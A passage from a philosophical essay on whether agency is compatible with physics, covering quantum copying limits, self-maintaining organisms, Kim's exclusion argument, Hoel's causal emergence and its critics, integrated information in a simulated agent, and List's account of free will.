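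Imperfect copying is possible, but the copies are poor. Their quality is measurable as fidelity, the probability that a copy passes a test for being in the original state. The best general method for turning one qubit into M equally good copies gives each a fidelity of

$$\frac{2M+1}{3M}$$

The fidelity of each copy is 0.83 when two are made and approaches 0.67 as the number of copies grows, compared with an average of 0.5 for a state picked at random. The more options the system compares, the worse its models become.

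Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the system's surroundings contain many qubits in the same state, which gives it unlimited perfect copies. The system tries one action on the first copy and another on the second, and should then apply the more successful action to a third. They prove that no quantum operation does this for every possible state. If an operation chooses correctly when one trial clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails, linearity determines what it does in intermediate cases. In those cases, it generally performs a mixture of the two actions.

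In one example, the system's goal is to have a qubit in state 0, and each qubit starts with a 75% chance of being found in that state. The system can leave the qubit alone or swap 0 and 1. The circuit that deliberates achieves a fidelity of only 0.625, so the system would do better to leave every qubit alone without deliberating, which gives 0.75.

This poor result comes partly from trying each action on only one copy. With unlimited copies, a circuit could try each action on 25 of them and apply whichever action gave more zeros, without a measurement. In this example, it would apply the right action with a probability of more than 99.9%, and the fidelity would rise almost to 0.75. Linearity still prevents a perfect choice for every state, but Adlam and colleagues' third condition requires only a reliable one. They could fairly reply that surroundings full of identical copies already serve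 as a classical record, and that such surroundings are rare in the real world.

The argument about copying is therefore stronger than the argument about choosing. Human beings consist of particles that obey quantum theory, but large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which keeps them close to one set of mutually exclusive states, such as definite positions. This process, called decoherence, lets brains and computers copy their records any number of times. A few isolated particles have no such records. If agency requires comparing options, it probably cannot exist at that level, however we describe the particles. An algorithmic description leaves the need for copyable records unstated because every ordinary computer meets it.

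A system that performs a single calculation on its input, as a thermostat does, needs no copies. Adlam and colleagues accept that a purely quantum system could perform such a calculation exactly. Their argument does not apply to Barzegar and colleagues' electron, or to the quantum systems that Fields and colleagues call agents, because none of these has to compare options.

Adlam and colleagues defend their demanding definition by arguing that theories of free will and of the quantum mind are meant to explain this kind of deliberation. They also cite Richens and colleagues' theorem as evidence that capable agents need world-models. These are good reasons to study deliberation, but they do not show that only deliberation counts as agency. A bacterium that swims toward food probably fails all three conditions, and so might a person who brakes at a red light out of habit.

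### Organisms that make themselves

The requirements proposed so far are all compatible with running an algorithm on suitable hardware. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that living agents are not computational at all.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm can run only after someone has defined the problem, including which symbols can occur and which rules apply to them. A chess program, for example, never has to work out whether the colour of the table matters. An organism, however, has to work out which of indefinitely many features of its surroundings matter. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and hold that even bacteria are capable of it. They argue that no algorithm can completely capture it, because rules of inference are useful only once an organism has turned an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one.

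They explain the ability by how organisms make and maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Because the cell would fall apart if this stopped, some things are good or bad for the cell itself. Barandiaran and colleagues require something similar of an agent, as do Moreno and Mossio. Barzegar and colleagues report that Moreno and Mossio count bacteria as agents but not viruses, because a virus has the relevant abilities only as part of a cell.

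This account plausibly explains how a system, unlike the thermostat, can have a goal of its own. But agency does not require complete self-maintenance, since a patient on a ventilator can still make decisions even though she cannot keep herself alive without help.

The argument that computation cannot capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them is weaker. Bacteria respond to sugar because natural selection favoured receptors for it. A receptor can detect what matters without representing everything irrelevant. Nobody had to define the problem first, but that does not show that a computer could not simulate the chemistry or the selection.

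A defender could answer that new things keep becoming relevant to living organisms. Feathers that had kept animals warm later helped them fly, and a program with a fixed list of variables such as "warmth" and "food" would have no variable for flight. This is a real problem for any description that fixes an organism's goals and options in advance. But a description of the particles would not need new variables when feathers acquired a new use, just as the rule of the Game of Life did not change when people discovered gliders. The problem therefore applies to high-level algorithms, and it is not clear that it affects computation in general.

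Self-production doesn't obviously prevent computation either. Enzymes make the membrane, and the membrane makes the enzymes possible. A simulation can follow this apparently circular process step by step, because at each moment the existing enzymes extend the existing membrane. Poundstone's self-reproducing machine would build a copy of itself even though every square on its grid follows the same short rule.

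Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing as a claim about what organisms are than as one about what computers can predict. A computer can calculate a planet's path even though the planet is not itself a calculation. Similarly, a perfect simulation of a cell might predict everything the cell does without being alive.

Whether a simulated agent is an agent depends on which part of agency is meant. A simulated storm doesn't wet the computer, but a simulated pocket calculator that gives 56 for 7 × 8 has really multiplied the numbers. Choosing is more like multiplying, because a program that simulates a strong chess player produces moves that can beat a human opponent. Self-maintenance is more like the storm. Sowinski and colleagues' simulated forager "dies" when the number representing its fuel reaches zero, but the computer's electricity supply does not depend on that number, and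 a researcher can restart the forager at any time.

The forager still has semantic information by the same formula that would apply to a real animal. This suggests that the formula measures how a system's information contributes to its persistence within a given description, but not whether anything is really at stake for the system.

Someone who thinks self-maintenance is essential can therefore deny that a chess program is an agent, however well it plans, because other people supply its power and repair its hardware. But agency could still be compatible with algorithms. A robot controlled by a program could in principle find its own energy and make its own replacement parts. It would then physically maintain itself, and an algorithm would still describe how it decided what to do.

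## Whether an agent causes anything its particles do not

When a thirsty woman decides to drink and reaches for a glass, the state of her nerves and muscles is enough to move her arm, so it is not obvious what her decision adds. She can lift the glass, which no single particle in her body can do. The harder question is whether she causes anything that all her particles together, arranged as they are, do not.

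In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) explains that a positive answer would require the woman and her decisions to depend on her particles at every moment, but also to be distinct from them and have effects that the particles do not. Wilson calls this combination metaphysical emergence. Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known reason to doubt that it ever occurs.

### The exclusion argument

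Applied to the woman and the glass, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical world.)
2. The woman's decision is not identical with any physical state.
3. Effects do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes at the same time.
4. Therefore, since the movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, her decision has no work left to do.

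The third premise allows for coincidences, such as two bullets hitting a man at the same moment, each enough to kill him. But it would be very strange if every human action had two causes in this way. Carroll and Parola's case against special laws for matter in brains supports the first premise.

Kim's main target is the non-reductive physicalist, who accepts the first two premises. A reductive physicalist can reject the second premise and say that the decision is the neural state, so it causes whatever the neural state causes. A strong emergentist can reject the first premise. Someone who accepts all three has to conclude that decisions cause nothing.

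A common objection is that the argument proves too much. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, points out that every science except microphysics assumes that the things it studies have effects. If the argument works against decisions, it seems to work against hearts and thermostats too, leaving causal power only at the lowest level of physics, or nowhere if there is no lowest level.

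Kim replied that a table weighing ten kilograms has effects that none of its molecules has, and that weighing ten kilograms is just a matter of having certain parts in a certain arrangement. This reasoning probably applies to the thermostat too. It applies to the woman's decision only if deciding is also just a matter of having certain parts in a certain arrangement, which non-reductive physicalists deny.

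### Causes that make a difference

The most influential reply questions what "cause" means. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red is not a cause. But she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so it seems more accurate to say she pecked at the scarlet one because it was red.

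List and the philosopher Peter Menzies (2009) turned this idea into a definition. F makes a difference to G when

$$(F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow G)\;\wedge\;(\neg F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\neg G)$$

where the arrow with a box means "if the first were true, the second would be". Red passes both parts of the test. If the triangle were red, the pigeon would peck, and if it were not red, she would not. Scarlet fails the second part, because a triangle that was not scarlet might well have been some other shade of red.

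The woman's decision corresponds to red, and her exact neural state to scarlet. If she had not decided to drink, she would not have reached for the glass. But if a few of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would still have decided to drink and reached for it. List and Menzies conclude that exclusion can work in the opposite direction from the one Kim had in mind, because when an effect does not depend on which physical state realises the higher-level cause, the higher-level cause makes the difference rather than the exact physical state.

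The more specific property can also be the one that makes the difference. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, the triangle's being scarlet would make the difference. A slight tremor in the woman's hand may depend on exactly which neurons fired. Difference-making therefore gives no level a general advantage, and finding out which level matters requires examining each effect.

James Woodward reaches a similar view by thinking about experiments. For him, a cause is something an experimenter could change from outside to change the effect. Repainting the triangle crimson makes no difference to the pigeon, but painting it green stops her pecking.

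Kim's defenders answer that making a difference to an effect is not the same as producing it. A gardener's failure to water the plants makes a difference to whether they die, but the failure does not push or pull on anything. The exclusion argument, they say, is about what produces the arm's movement, and the nerves and muscles produce it whatever else makes a difference. This is a fair account of what Kim meant by a cause, but his notion is too strict for many ordinary cases. When a thermostat turns off a boiler, its switch opens and the current stops. The thermostat passes no energy to the boiler at that moment, yet it would be odd to deny that it caused the boiler to shut off.

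A reductionist could also answer that scarlet was the wrong property to compare with red, and cite instead the property of reflecting light in any one of the ways that count as red. This property is physical, though complicated, and it makes exactly the same difference to the pigeon as being red. Similarly, the cause of the woman's movement could be her being in any one of a long list of neural states that realise her decision. Whether being in one of the listed states counts as a physical property is the earlier dispute about translating "she ordered 500 shares" into physical terms. Difference-making does not settle that dispute, because both sides would agree about the result of every experiment on the woman.

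Another objection concerns the experiments themselves. To test whether something is a cause, scientists usually try to change it while keeping the other possible causes fixed. Nobody can change the woman's decision while keeping all her particles as they were, because the decision supervenes on them. So no experiment could show what the decision does on its own. Woodward replies that demanding such an experiment is a mistake. Warming a room is a good way to test whether temperature opens a thermostat's switch, even though nobody can change the room's temperature without also changing the motion of its air molecules.

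### Effective information

A reductionist can accept that people find it useful to talk about decisions and temperatures. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes what it calls the null hypothesis of reductionism, that higher-level descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited. On this view, the detailed description contains all the information, and the higher-level one is a compressed version of it.

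The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued against this hypothesis for over a decade by measuring causation at different levels. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (Hoel, 2016) argues that a coarse model of a system can be more informative about its causal structure than a fully detailed one. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

His measure at that time was effective information. Imagine that an experimenter sets a system to each of its n possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits by which knowing the present state c reduces uncertainty about the next state e:

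$$EI=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{e}P(e\mid c)\,\log_2\frac{P(e\mid c)}{P(e)}$$

Here P(e) is the overall probability of e in this experiment. Effective information reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when every state leads to a different next state with certainty. It is zero when the next state does not depend on the present one. *Flickering Emergences* explains the equal weighting as an approximation to experimental intervention, since it prevents the result from depending on which states are common.

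Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, with equal probability. From the eighth, it always stays where it is. If the system is in one of the first seven states, knowing which one tells the experimenter only that the next state will not be the eighth. This is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Knowing that it is in the eighth state identifies the next state out of eight, which is worth 3 bits. The average is

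$$\tfrac78\times0.19+\tfrac18\times3\approx0.54\text{ bits}$$

The first seven states can be grouped into one macrostate, A, with the eighth as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the present macrostate gives exactly 1 bit of information about the next. The two-state description therefore has more effective information than the eight-state one, although it leaves out the differences among the first seven states.

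Hoel explains the gain by comparing it to error correction in *now published my new theory of emergence*, a post in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. A phone encodes a signal so that it survives noise on the line. Similarly, many microstates count as the same macrostate, so small random differences among them no longer matter. In the eight-state example, the noise is the shuffling among the first seven states.

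### The weights behind the gain

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was not persuaded. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he summarised the claim as the idea that large-scale systems can contain information that is relevant to predicting their behaviour but can't be reduced to information about their building blocks. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

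As Aaronson put it, the claim would contradict the data-processing inequality, the basic theorem that a summary of data cannot contain more information about anything than the data themselves. Anyone who knows which of the eight states the system is in also knows whether it is in A or B, so the two-state description cannot predict anything that the eight-state one cannot.

The figures of 0.54 and 1 are compatible with the theorem because they come from different experiments. The experimenter puts the system in the eighth state one time in eight in the first experiment and half the time in the second. The next table shows the figure for each description under each set of weights.

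| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states | 1/8 for each state | 0.54 |
| Two states | 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B | 0.54 |
| Eight states | 1/14 for each of the first seven and 1/2 for the eighth | 1 |
| Two states | 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B | 1 |

The second row shows the problem for Hoel's original theory. If all eight microstates are equally likely, the system is in A seven times out of eight, and the value for the two-state description is

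$$-\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac78-\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac18\approx0.54\text{ bits}$$

which is exactly the value for the eight-state description. The whole gain comes from setting B more often.

Abel Jansma and Hoel justify changing the weights in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) with the example of a light switch. To find out what the switch does, we compare "up" with "down", and we don't count the atoms in each position to decide how often to try it. This is a sensible way to study switches, but it justifies only asking different questions at different levels. A higher score on a different set of questions is weak evidence that the coarse level has causal power that the detailed level lacks.

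### Mixing causes together

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee accept that states with the same effects can go into one macrostate, but they show that Hoel's method also merges states with different effects. In another of Hoel's eight-state examples, the first seven states differ in how likely they are to lead to one another. The detailed description has 0.81 bits, but the method still merges all seven states because the merged description has 1 bit.

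Eberhardt and Lee compare macrostates whose microstates have different effects to total cholesterol. If one kind of cholesterol protects the heart and another harms it, raising someone's total cholesterol has no definite effect, because the effect depends on which kind rises. Hoel's method gives a definite answer by averaging over all the microstates in a macrostate with equal weight. Eberhardt and Lee see no reason why setting a room to a given temperature should mean setting it to an equal mixture of every arrangement of molecules with that temperature, including very uneven ones. They add that if one microstate keeps a caged animal alive and another kills it, the average describes an animal that is half dead.

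How serious this is depends on which effect we want to predict. Eberhardt and Lee note that a coarse description of a penalty kick may be enough for a goalkeeper who needs to know only whether the ball will go left or right. Predicting exactly where the ball will hit the net may require every detail. In Hoel's second example, all seven states lead back to the same group of seven, so merging them is harmless if we want to know only whether the system will stay in the group. But Eberhardt and Lee also found a three-state system in which the method merges two states even though their transition probabilities differ by a total of 0.8 out of a possible 2. With slightly different probabilities, the method would have kept the two states separate.

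Their other main objection is about time. With effective information, the coarse description usually depends on whether one first groups the states and then follows the system for two steps, or first works out what happens over two steps and then groups the states. One might expect both orders to give the same description.

Suppose a hamster lives in one of three boxes. Two are connected, and each minute a hamster in either of them has a 20% chance of moving to the other. The third is sealed. Over one minute, the three-box description has more effective information (1.10 bits) than the description "connected boxes or sealed box" (1 bit). Over two minutes, the chance that a hamster in the connected boxes ends up in the other one rises to 32%. The three-box description then has 0.98 bits, which is less than the coarser description's 1 bit.

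It makes sense that a coarser description suits a longer period, since the hamster's starting box gradually stops mattering. But if effective information measures where a system's causal power lies, then checking the boxes less often moves that power from one level to another. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that the measure partly reflects the investigator's choices. Those choices resemble the ones Abel and colleagues include in a frame.

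### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel revised the theory in response to such criticisms. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two quantities that he finds in most measures of causation. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. Its necessity depends on how likely e would be without c:

$$\text{suff}=P(e\mid c),\qquad \text{nec}=1-P(e\mid \text{not }c)$$

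He illustrates them with a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The exact state of every air molecule in the room was sufficient for the reading but not necessary, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The room's temperature was both sufficient and necessary.

For a whole system, Hoel uses two related quantities. Determinism is high when each state has few possible successors, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successors. His new score is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effective information divided by its maximum:

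$$CP=\text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy}=\frac{EI}{\log_2 n}$$

Hoel recommends equal weights in the new theory but says they are no longer needed to detect emergence. This holds in the eight-state example, where the detailed description scores 0.54/3, or 0.18. The two-state description scores higher both with equal weights (1) and with weights of 7/8 and 1/8 (0.54).

But with matching weights the number of bits is the same at both levels. The score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 only because the method divides by log₂ 2 instead of log₂ 8. The score measures how close a description comes to the most information a description of its size could convey, so a small description can score well because its maximum is low. For the hamster, the three-box description gives more information about the next minute than the coarser one (1.10 bits against 1), but it scores 0.70 while the coarser one scores 1.

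Sufficiency and necessity give Hoel a better argument, because they do not involve dividing by the number of states. Suppose the effect is that the system is still among the first seven states. Being in state 3 is sufficient for this, but six of the other seven states would also have led to it. If the experimenter had chosen among those seven at random, the necessity of state 3 would therefore be only 1/7. Being in A is both fully sufficient and fully necessary, whatever weights the experimenter gives the states. State 3 is to A as scarlet is to red. The most defensible part of causal emergence is therefore a quantitative version of difference-making, and Kim's defenders can answer it in the same ways, for instance by saying that "being in one of states 1 to 7" is a statement about microstates.

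*Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence appears in more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, and that effective information is the most conservative of them. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one formula. However, Hoel's explanation is that the measures agree because they all combine sufficiency and necessity, so they are not fully independent evidence.

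The revised theory also no longer selects a single best level. In the original version, the level with the most effective information excluded all the others, including the microphysical one, which reversed Kim's argument. Hoel now thinks this was counterintuitive. Each level now gets credit for what it adds to the score of the levels below it, and the detailed level keeps its own share. Suppose four of a system's eight states each lead to a single state of their own, while the other four move at random among themselves. The detailed description scores 0.67. Merging those last four states raises the score to 1, so Hoel credits the coarser levels with a third of the total.

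### Comparing every level

Hoel's 2025 version followed a single path from fine to coarse descriptions. Jansma and Hoel instead compare every possible grouping of a system's states, which means 4,140 groupings for a system with eight states. A grouping contributes something if it scores higher than every finer grouping whose groups can be merged to form it.

Most groupings of a system's states contribute nothing. In one six-state system, the detailed description scores 0.63. Sorting the states into three suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while an arbitrary grouping into three classes lowers it to 0.13 because it mixes unrelated states. In a five-state system, only five of the 52 groupings contribute. The largest contribution comes from the grouping with three classes: the starting state, the two states the system cycles between, and the two states in which it can end up. Jansma and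 Hoel also show how to design a system in which only one coarse level contributes. They use loops of states in which the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Treating a whole loop as one state simplifies it, but grouping only some of its states does not.

The new theory answers the earlier mathematical criticisms, as its proponents say, but only in part. It can detect a gain without changing the weights between levels, although the gain may come from the smaller divisor. Hoel's 2025 version also requires every grouping to track the detailed system exactly over five steps from every starting state, which excludes many of the mixtures that worried Eberhardt and Lee. But Jansma and Hoel dropped this requirement. They report that this made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. Their method can therefore give credit to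 a coarse description that has no laws of its own.

Hoel makes the opposite complaint about theories that require only that a level have its own laws, because a trivial description that puts every state of the system in one class meets that requirement but contributes nothing to the system's causal workings.

Jansma and Hoel propose that human freedom and autonomy require the psychological level to be one of the levels that contribute to the causal workings of the brain and body. Nobody has tested whether it is. Their largest systems had 40 states, and their method requires knowing every transition probability in advance. A brain has far too many states for anyone to realistically know them all.

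### When the particles leave no uncertainty

Causal emergence requires some uncertainty at the detailed level, either about which state comes next or about which state came before. Hoel acknowledges that there is no emergence if every microstate has exactly one possible successor and no two microstates share a successor, because the detailed description then already has the highest possible score.

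In classical mechanics, the exact present state of an isolated system fixes both its future and its past. If the basic laws for all the particles in the world work this way, then by Hoel's measure there would be no causal emergence at the level that Kim's argument is about.

Hoel replies that this holds only for a model of the entire universe. He argues that causation would no longer apply there, because nothing outside the universe could intervene on it. In a model of anything smaller, such as a thermostat, outside disturbances make the next microstate uncertain. He adds that the basic laws may involve real chance, which chaotic systems can amplify.

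His reply defends causal emergence well as a tool for ordinary science, where every model leaves something out, but it is less useful against Kim. If the uncertainty about a thermostat's next microstate comes only from air molecules that the model leaves out, adding them would reduce the advantage of the coarse level. A critic could say that the measured advantage reflects the limits of the model.

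### The whole and the sum of the parts

Another group of researchers measures emergence by comparing a whole with its parts taken separately. Let V be a feature of the whole system, and let X¹, X² and so on be the states of its parts. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, start from the following measure, where t′ is a later time than t:

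$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t'})-\sum_i I(X^i_t;V_{t'})$$

If Ψ is above zero, the feature predicts more about its own future than the sum of what each part predicts alone.

For example, two switches are equally likely to match or differ. Every minute, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to flip both or leave both alone. Neither action changes whether the switches match, so knowing whether they match now gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match in a minute. The position of either switch alone gives no information about that, so Ψ is 1 bit.

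In large systems, the sum counts shared information many times. If each of ten birds carries the same bit about which way their flock will turn, the measure subtracts ten bits from one and gives −9. Sas and colleagues correct this by adding back nine copies of the shared bit, which brings the result to zero. They report that their corrected measures detect emergence in simulated and real flocking data.

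A related measure compares how well the whole and the separate parts predict the future of some of the parts. The researchers call this downward causation, which suggests that the whole acts on its parts, but they caution that measures of information capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. The measure shows that some facts belong to the arrangement of the parts and not to any part alone. For example, whether the two switches differ depends on both of them. Kim accepted that there are such facts when he discussed the table.

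### An agent made of 72 gates

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies a measure of this general kind to a simulated creature that behaves like an agent. The creature moves left and right along the bottom of a small grid while blocks fall diagonally toward it. It has two sensors, which detect whether a block is overhead, and two motors. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid blocks 4 or 5 units wide, and it succeeds 97.7% of the time.

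At the coarse level, the creature's control system has seven elements: two sensors, three internal elements (A, B and C) and two motors. Each is either on or off. Albantakis and colleagues built this system out of 72 simple parts, nearly all of them logic gates such as AND and OR. A, B, C and the motors each consist of 10 to 17 gates. The coarse elements update once every four time steps of the gates, and each takes the state of its output gate at the end of those four steps.

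They compared the two levels using integrated information, a quantity from a theory that Giulio Tononi first developed to explain consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues work out how the present state of each part, and of each combination of parts, constrains what came before and what comes next. They call the full set of these constraints a cause-effect structure, C. They then cut the connections from one part of the system to the rest and measure how much C changes. Integrated information, written Φ, is the change produced by the least damaging cut:

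$$\Phi=\min_{\text{cuts}}\,D\big(C,\;C_{\text{cut}}\big)$$

where D is a measure of the difference between two structures. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero, and the theory treats the system as a collection of separate things. A high Φ means that the parts constrain one another so thoroughly that no cut leaves the structure nearly intact.

For the 43 gates that make up A, B and C, Φ was 0.032. The least damaging cut affected just the two gates on either side of it. Φ was higher for A, B and C as coarse elements, because the same cut also changed how A and C constrained B. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the coarse system is more autonomous than the gates that compose it.

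In the theory, Φ also determines where the agent ends. The sensors influence A, B and C but receive nothing back from them, and the motors receive signals but send none. Including either would reduce Φ to zero, so the sensors and motors count as part of the environment. This gives the creature a boundary that no observer has to draw, but an odd one, because the creature's own movements take place outside it.

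Albantakis and colleagues next asked what caused the creature to move left, which it does when the first motor is on and the second is off. Each motor is an AND gate, so it is on only when both of its inputs are on. The first motor was on because both its inputs were on. The chance of this is 1/4 before we know the motor's state and 1 once we know it is on, so the strength of the cause is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The second motor was off because one particular input was off. Learning that an AND gate is off raises the chance that a given input is off from 1/2 to 2/3, so the strength of this cause is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

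These are two separate causes, and at the level of gates the method finds no further cause for the combination of one motor on and the other off. At the coarse level, it finds one. The first sensor and A were off and C was on, and this combination caused the first motor to be on, with a strength of 1.30 bits. A's being off caused the second motor to be off, with a strength of 0.25 bits. The same combination of the first sensor, A and C also caused the two motor states together, with an additional 0.35 bits that did not come from either motor alone. Albantakis and colleagues infer that "move left" has a causal explanation at the coarse level but not at the level of the gates.

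A reductionist can reasonably reply that the state of a coarse element is just the state of its output gate, so "A is off" means that one particular gate is off. The joint cause therefore consists of the states of three gates, four small time steps before the creature moved. A gate-by-gate description can include those three states and skip the steps in between. The gate-level search found no joint cause because it went back one small step at a time, and the two motors have no inputs in common one step back.

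Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes further back, through a run of 32 small time steps. They found that causal influence was concentrated in the output gates of A, B and C at every fourth step, which matches the coarse description. This suggests that a researcher with only the wiring diagram might discover the right level. However, they had built the levels into the creature by routing each group's signals through a single output gate, so it is not surprising that they could find them again. They also could not test every way of grouping the gates, so a smaller set or some intermediate level might have a higher Φ than the grouping they chose.

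They accept that someone could predict every move the creature makes from its gates alone, but say that explaining the moves causally requires the coarse level. Kim could agree about the prediction and still press his argument, because his first premise requires only that the gates suffice for the movement, as they do in this creature.

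## Choice, reasons and moral standing

Most people who find a physical account of agency threatening are worried about what it implies for their own lives, not about causal exclusion. They fear that if they are only particles, they could never have acted differently, their actions are not their own, those actions can be unusual but never mistaken, and nobody has more reason to care about a person than about a stone. A reduction might justify some of these fears and not others.

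### Alternatives

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that deterministic physics does not imply that a person can act in only one way, though it seems to. Physics is deterministic if the laws and the complete state of the world at one moment fix everything that happens later. Suppose it is, and a woman walking home reaches a fork where both roads are equally quick. On List's view, it does not follow that she can take only one of them.

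Let m₁ and m₂ be two complete physical states that differ only in the exact timing of a few nerve signals. Given the laws, she walks left if the state is m₁ and right if it is m₂. Her beliefs, desires and visible surroundings are the same in both, so m₁ and m₂ form a single agent-level state, A.

| Level | Possible histories | Do they branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | m₁, then left; m₂, then right | No |
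| Agent | A, then left; A, then right | Yes |

To state this exactly, let h be a possible history and h_t the part of it up to time t. A level is deterministic if, for any two possible histories and any time,

$$h_t=h'_t\;\Rightarrow\;h=h'$$

The physical histories meet this condition, but the agent-level histories do not, because both contain A and then diverge. List calls an action agentially possible if it occurs in some agent-level history that matches the actual one up to the present. Taking either road is agentially possible for the woman, although she could not have taken the other road without some physical difference.

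Compatibilists think free will and determinism can both be real. Many of them take "she could have turned right" to mean that she would have done so if she had tried. List thinks this reading is too weak, because that conditional could be true of someone whose obsession prevents her from trying. He requires the alternative to be possible given the agent's actual psychological state.

List finds support in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", on which the word always means "can in view of" something. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List argues that when we ask whether Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the entire physical history of the world.

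An obvious objection is that this openness is only ignorance. A coin that has been tossed and covered could be heads or tails as far as we know, but it has already landed. The woman is likewise already in m₁ or m₂, and anyone who knew which could say which road she will take. In Horgan's interview with him, *Free Will Is Real*, List acknowledges that some people interpret higher-level indeterminism this way, and says that he argues against them in his 2019 book. In his earlier paper, he answers a similar charge, that he has defined free will into existence, by saying that beliefs and desires are also identifiable only at a higher level, and few people doubt that they are real. In LSE's *The naturalistic case for free will part 3* (2019), he makes the same comparison with weather, markets and economies. He adds that the sciences of behaviour need alternatives, because adding an option can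 change what a theory predicts someone will do even if she never takes it.

This answers part of the objection. Whether m₁ and m₂ belong to the same agent-level state does not depend on what anyone knows, and a being who could see every particle would agree that the woman's beliefs and desires are compatible with both roads. But a roulette ball's approximate speed is also compatible with many numbers, so openness alone is not enough for choice. List also requires the system to be an intentional agent whose mental states make the difference to what it does. He denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will because we can explain their behavior just as well without mentioning choices.

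Openness also has a cost, because it conflicts with informational closure, which requires that the details of the parts add nothing to a prediction. In a deterministic world, the details predict everything, so what they add is all the uncertainty that the agent level leaves:

$$I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}\mid Z_{\text{past}})=H(Z_{\text{future}}\mid Z_{\text{past}})$$

Here X is the physical process, Z is the agent-level one, and H is uncertainty in bits. If the two roads are equally likely, this equals 1 bit. So if physics is deterministic, an agent level with open alternatives cannot be closed, and some detail missing from a description of her beliefs and desires determines which road she takes.

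That conclusion is inferred from the two definitions and is not List's own, but it sharpens an objection he discusses, that an open choice is a fluke. He answers with the example of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to withdraw his criticism. In List's view Luther could have withdrawn it, even though only standing firm fitted his convictions, because an action can be possible without being rational. If Luther would have stood firm in 99 out of 100 equally likely physical versions of his state, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the physical details decide very little. The woman's reasons favour neither road, but not much depends on which she takes. Evenly balanced reasons are more troubling when someone is choosing between two careers, because a physical detail that means nothing to her then settles the course of her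 life.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List has built his conclusion into a definition. If only the agent-level past has to stay fixed when we ask what someone can do, then the physical past places no further limit on her, which is exactly what List's opponents deny. Birch instead proposes that an agent-level future is open to someone only together with a physical future that is also possible. Let p₀ be the initial physical state of the universe, l the laws of physics, Ψ the mapping from physical to agent-level states, and a the woman's turning left. Given determinism,

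$$\Box\big((p_0\wedge l\wedge\Psi)\rightarrow a\big)$$

She cannot make p₀, l or Ψ false, so she cannot make *a* false. If she is in m₁, turning right would require her to have been in m₂ instead, and she can no longer bring that about. Some compatibilists deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, but *No easy compatibilism* notes that many philosophers find this denial too hard to accept.

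Birch accepts that List can reject the principle Birch uses to link the two levels, but points out that people readily use "can" about physical events, as when they say they can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. Gebharter also argues, using a probabilistic model built on assumptions he attributes to List, that physical determinism rules out agent-level alternatives. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details bear on what an agent can do.

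Physical details outside the woman's agent-level state can seem to affect whether she can leave. Suppose the door will lock in the next second if one particular atom decays. Her agent-level state is the same whether or not this is about to happen, so List's definition implies that she can leave even when the door is about to lock. As a possible repair, he mentions also requiring that she would succeed if she tried.

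Birch seems right that List's model shows only that List's view is consistent, not that it is true. The rest of List's case depends on the sciences of behaviour, which may support it less than he thinks. An economist who treats tea and coffee as a customer's options takes no position on whether a customer who chose coffee could have chosen tea if the past of every particle had been the same. Her predictions would be the same either way. Her work is good evidence that people have options in some sense, but whether such options are enough to justify blame is a further question.

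### Laws that belong to the agent

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) take nearly the opposite approach to List. They give the agent level deterministic laws of its own, whereas in List's account it is real despite lacking them.

They argue that if a higher-level feature X is a function of the physical state x, then any law that mentions X can be rewritten using x alone, so X has no causal role. They therefore look for something at the higher level that is not a function of x.

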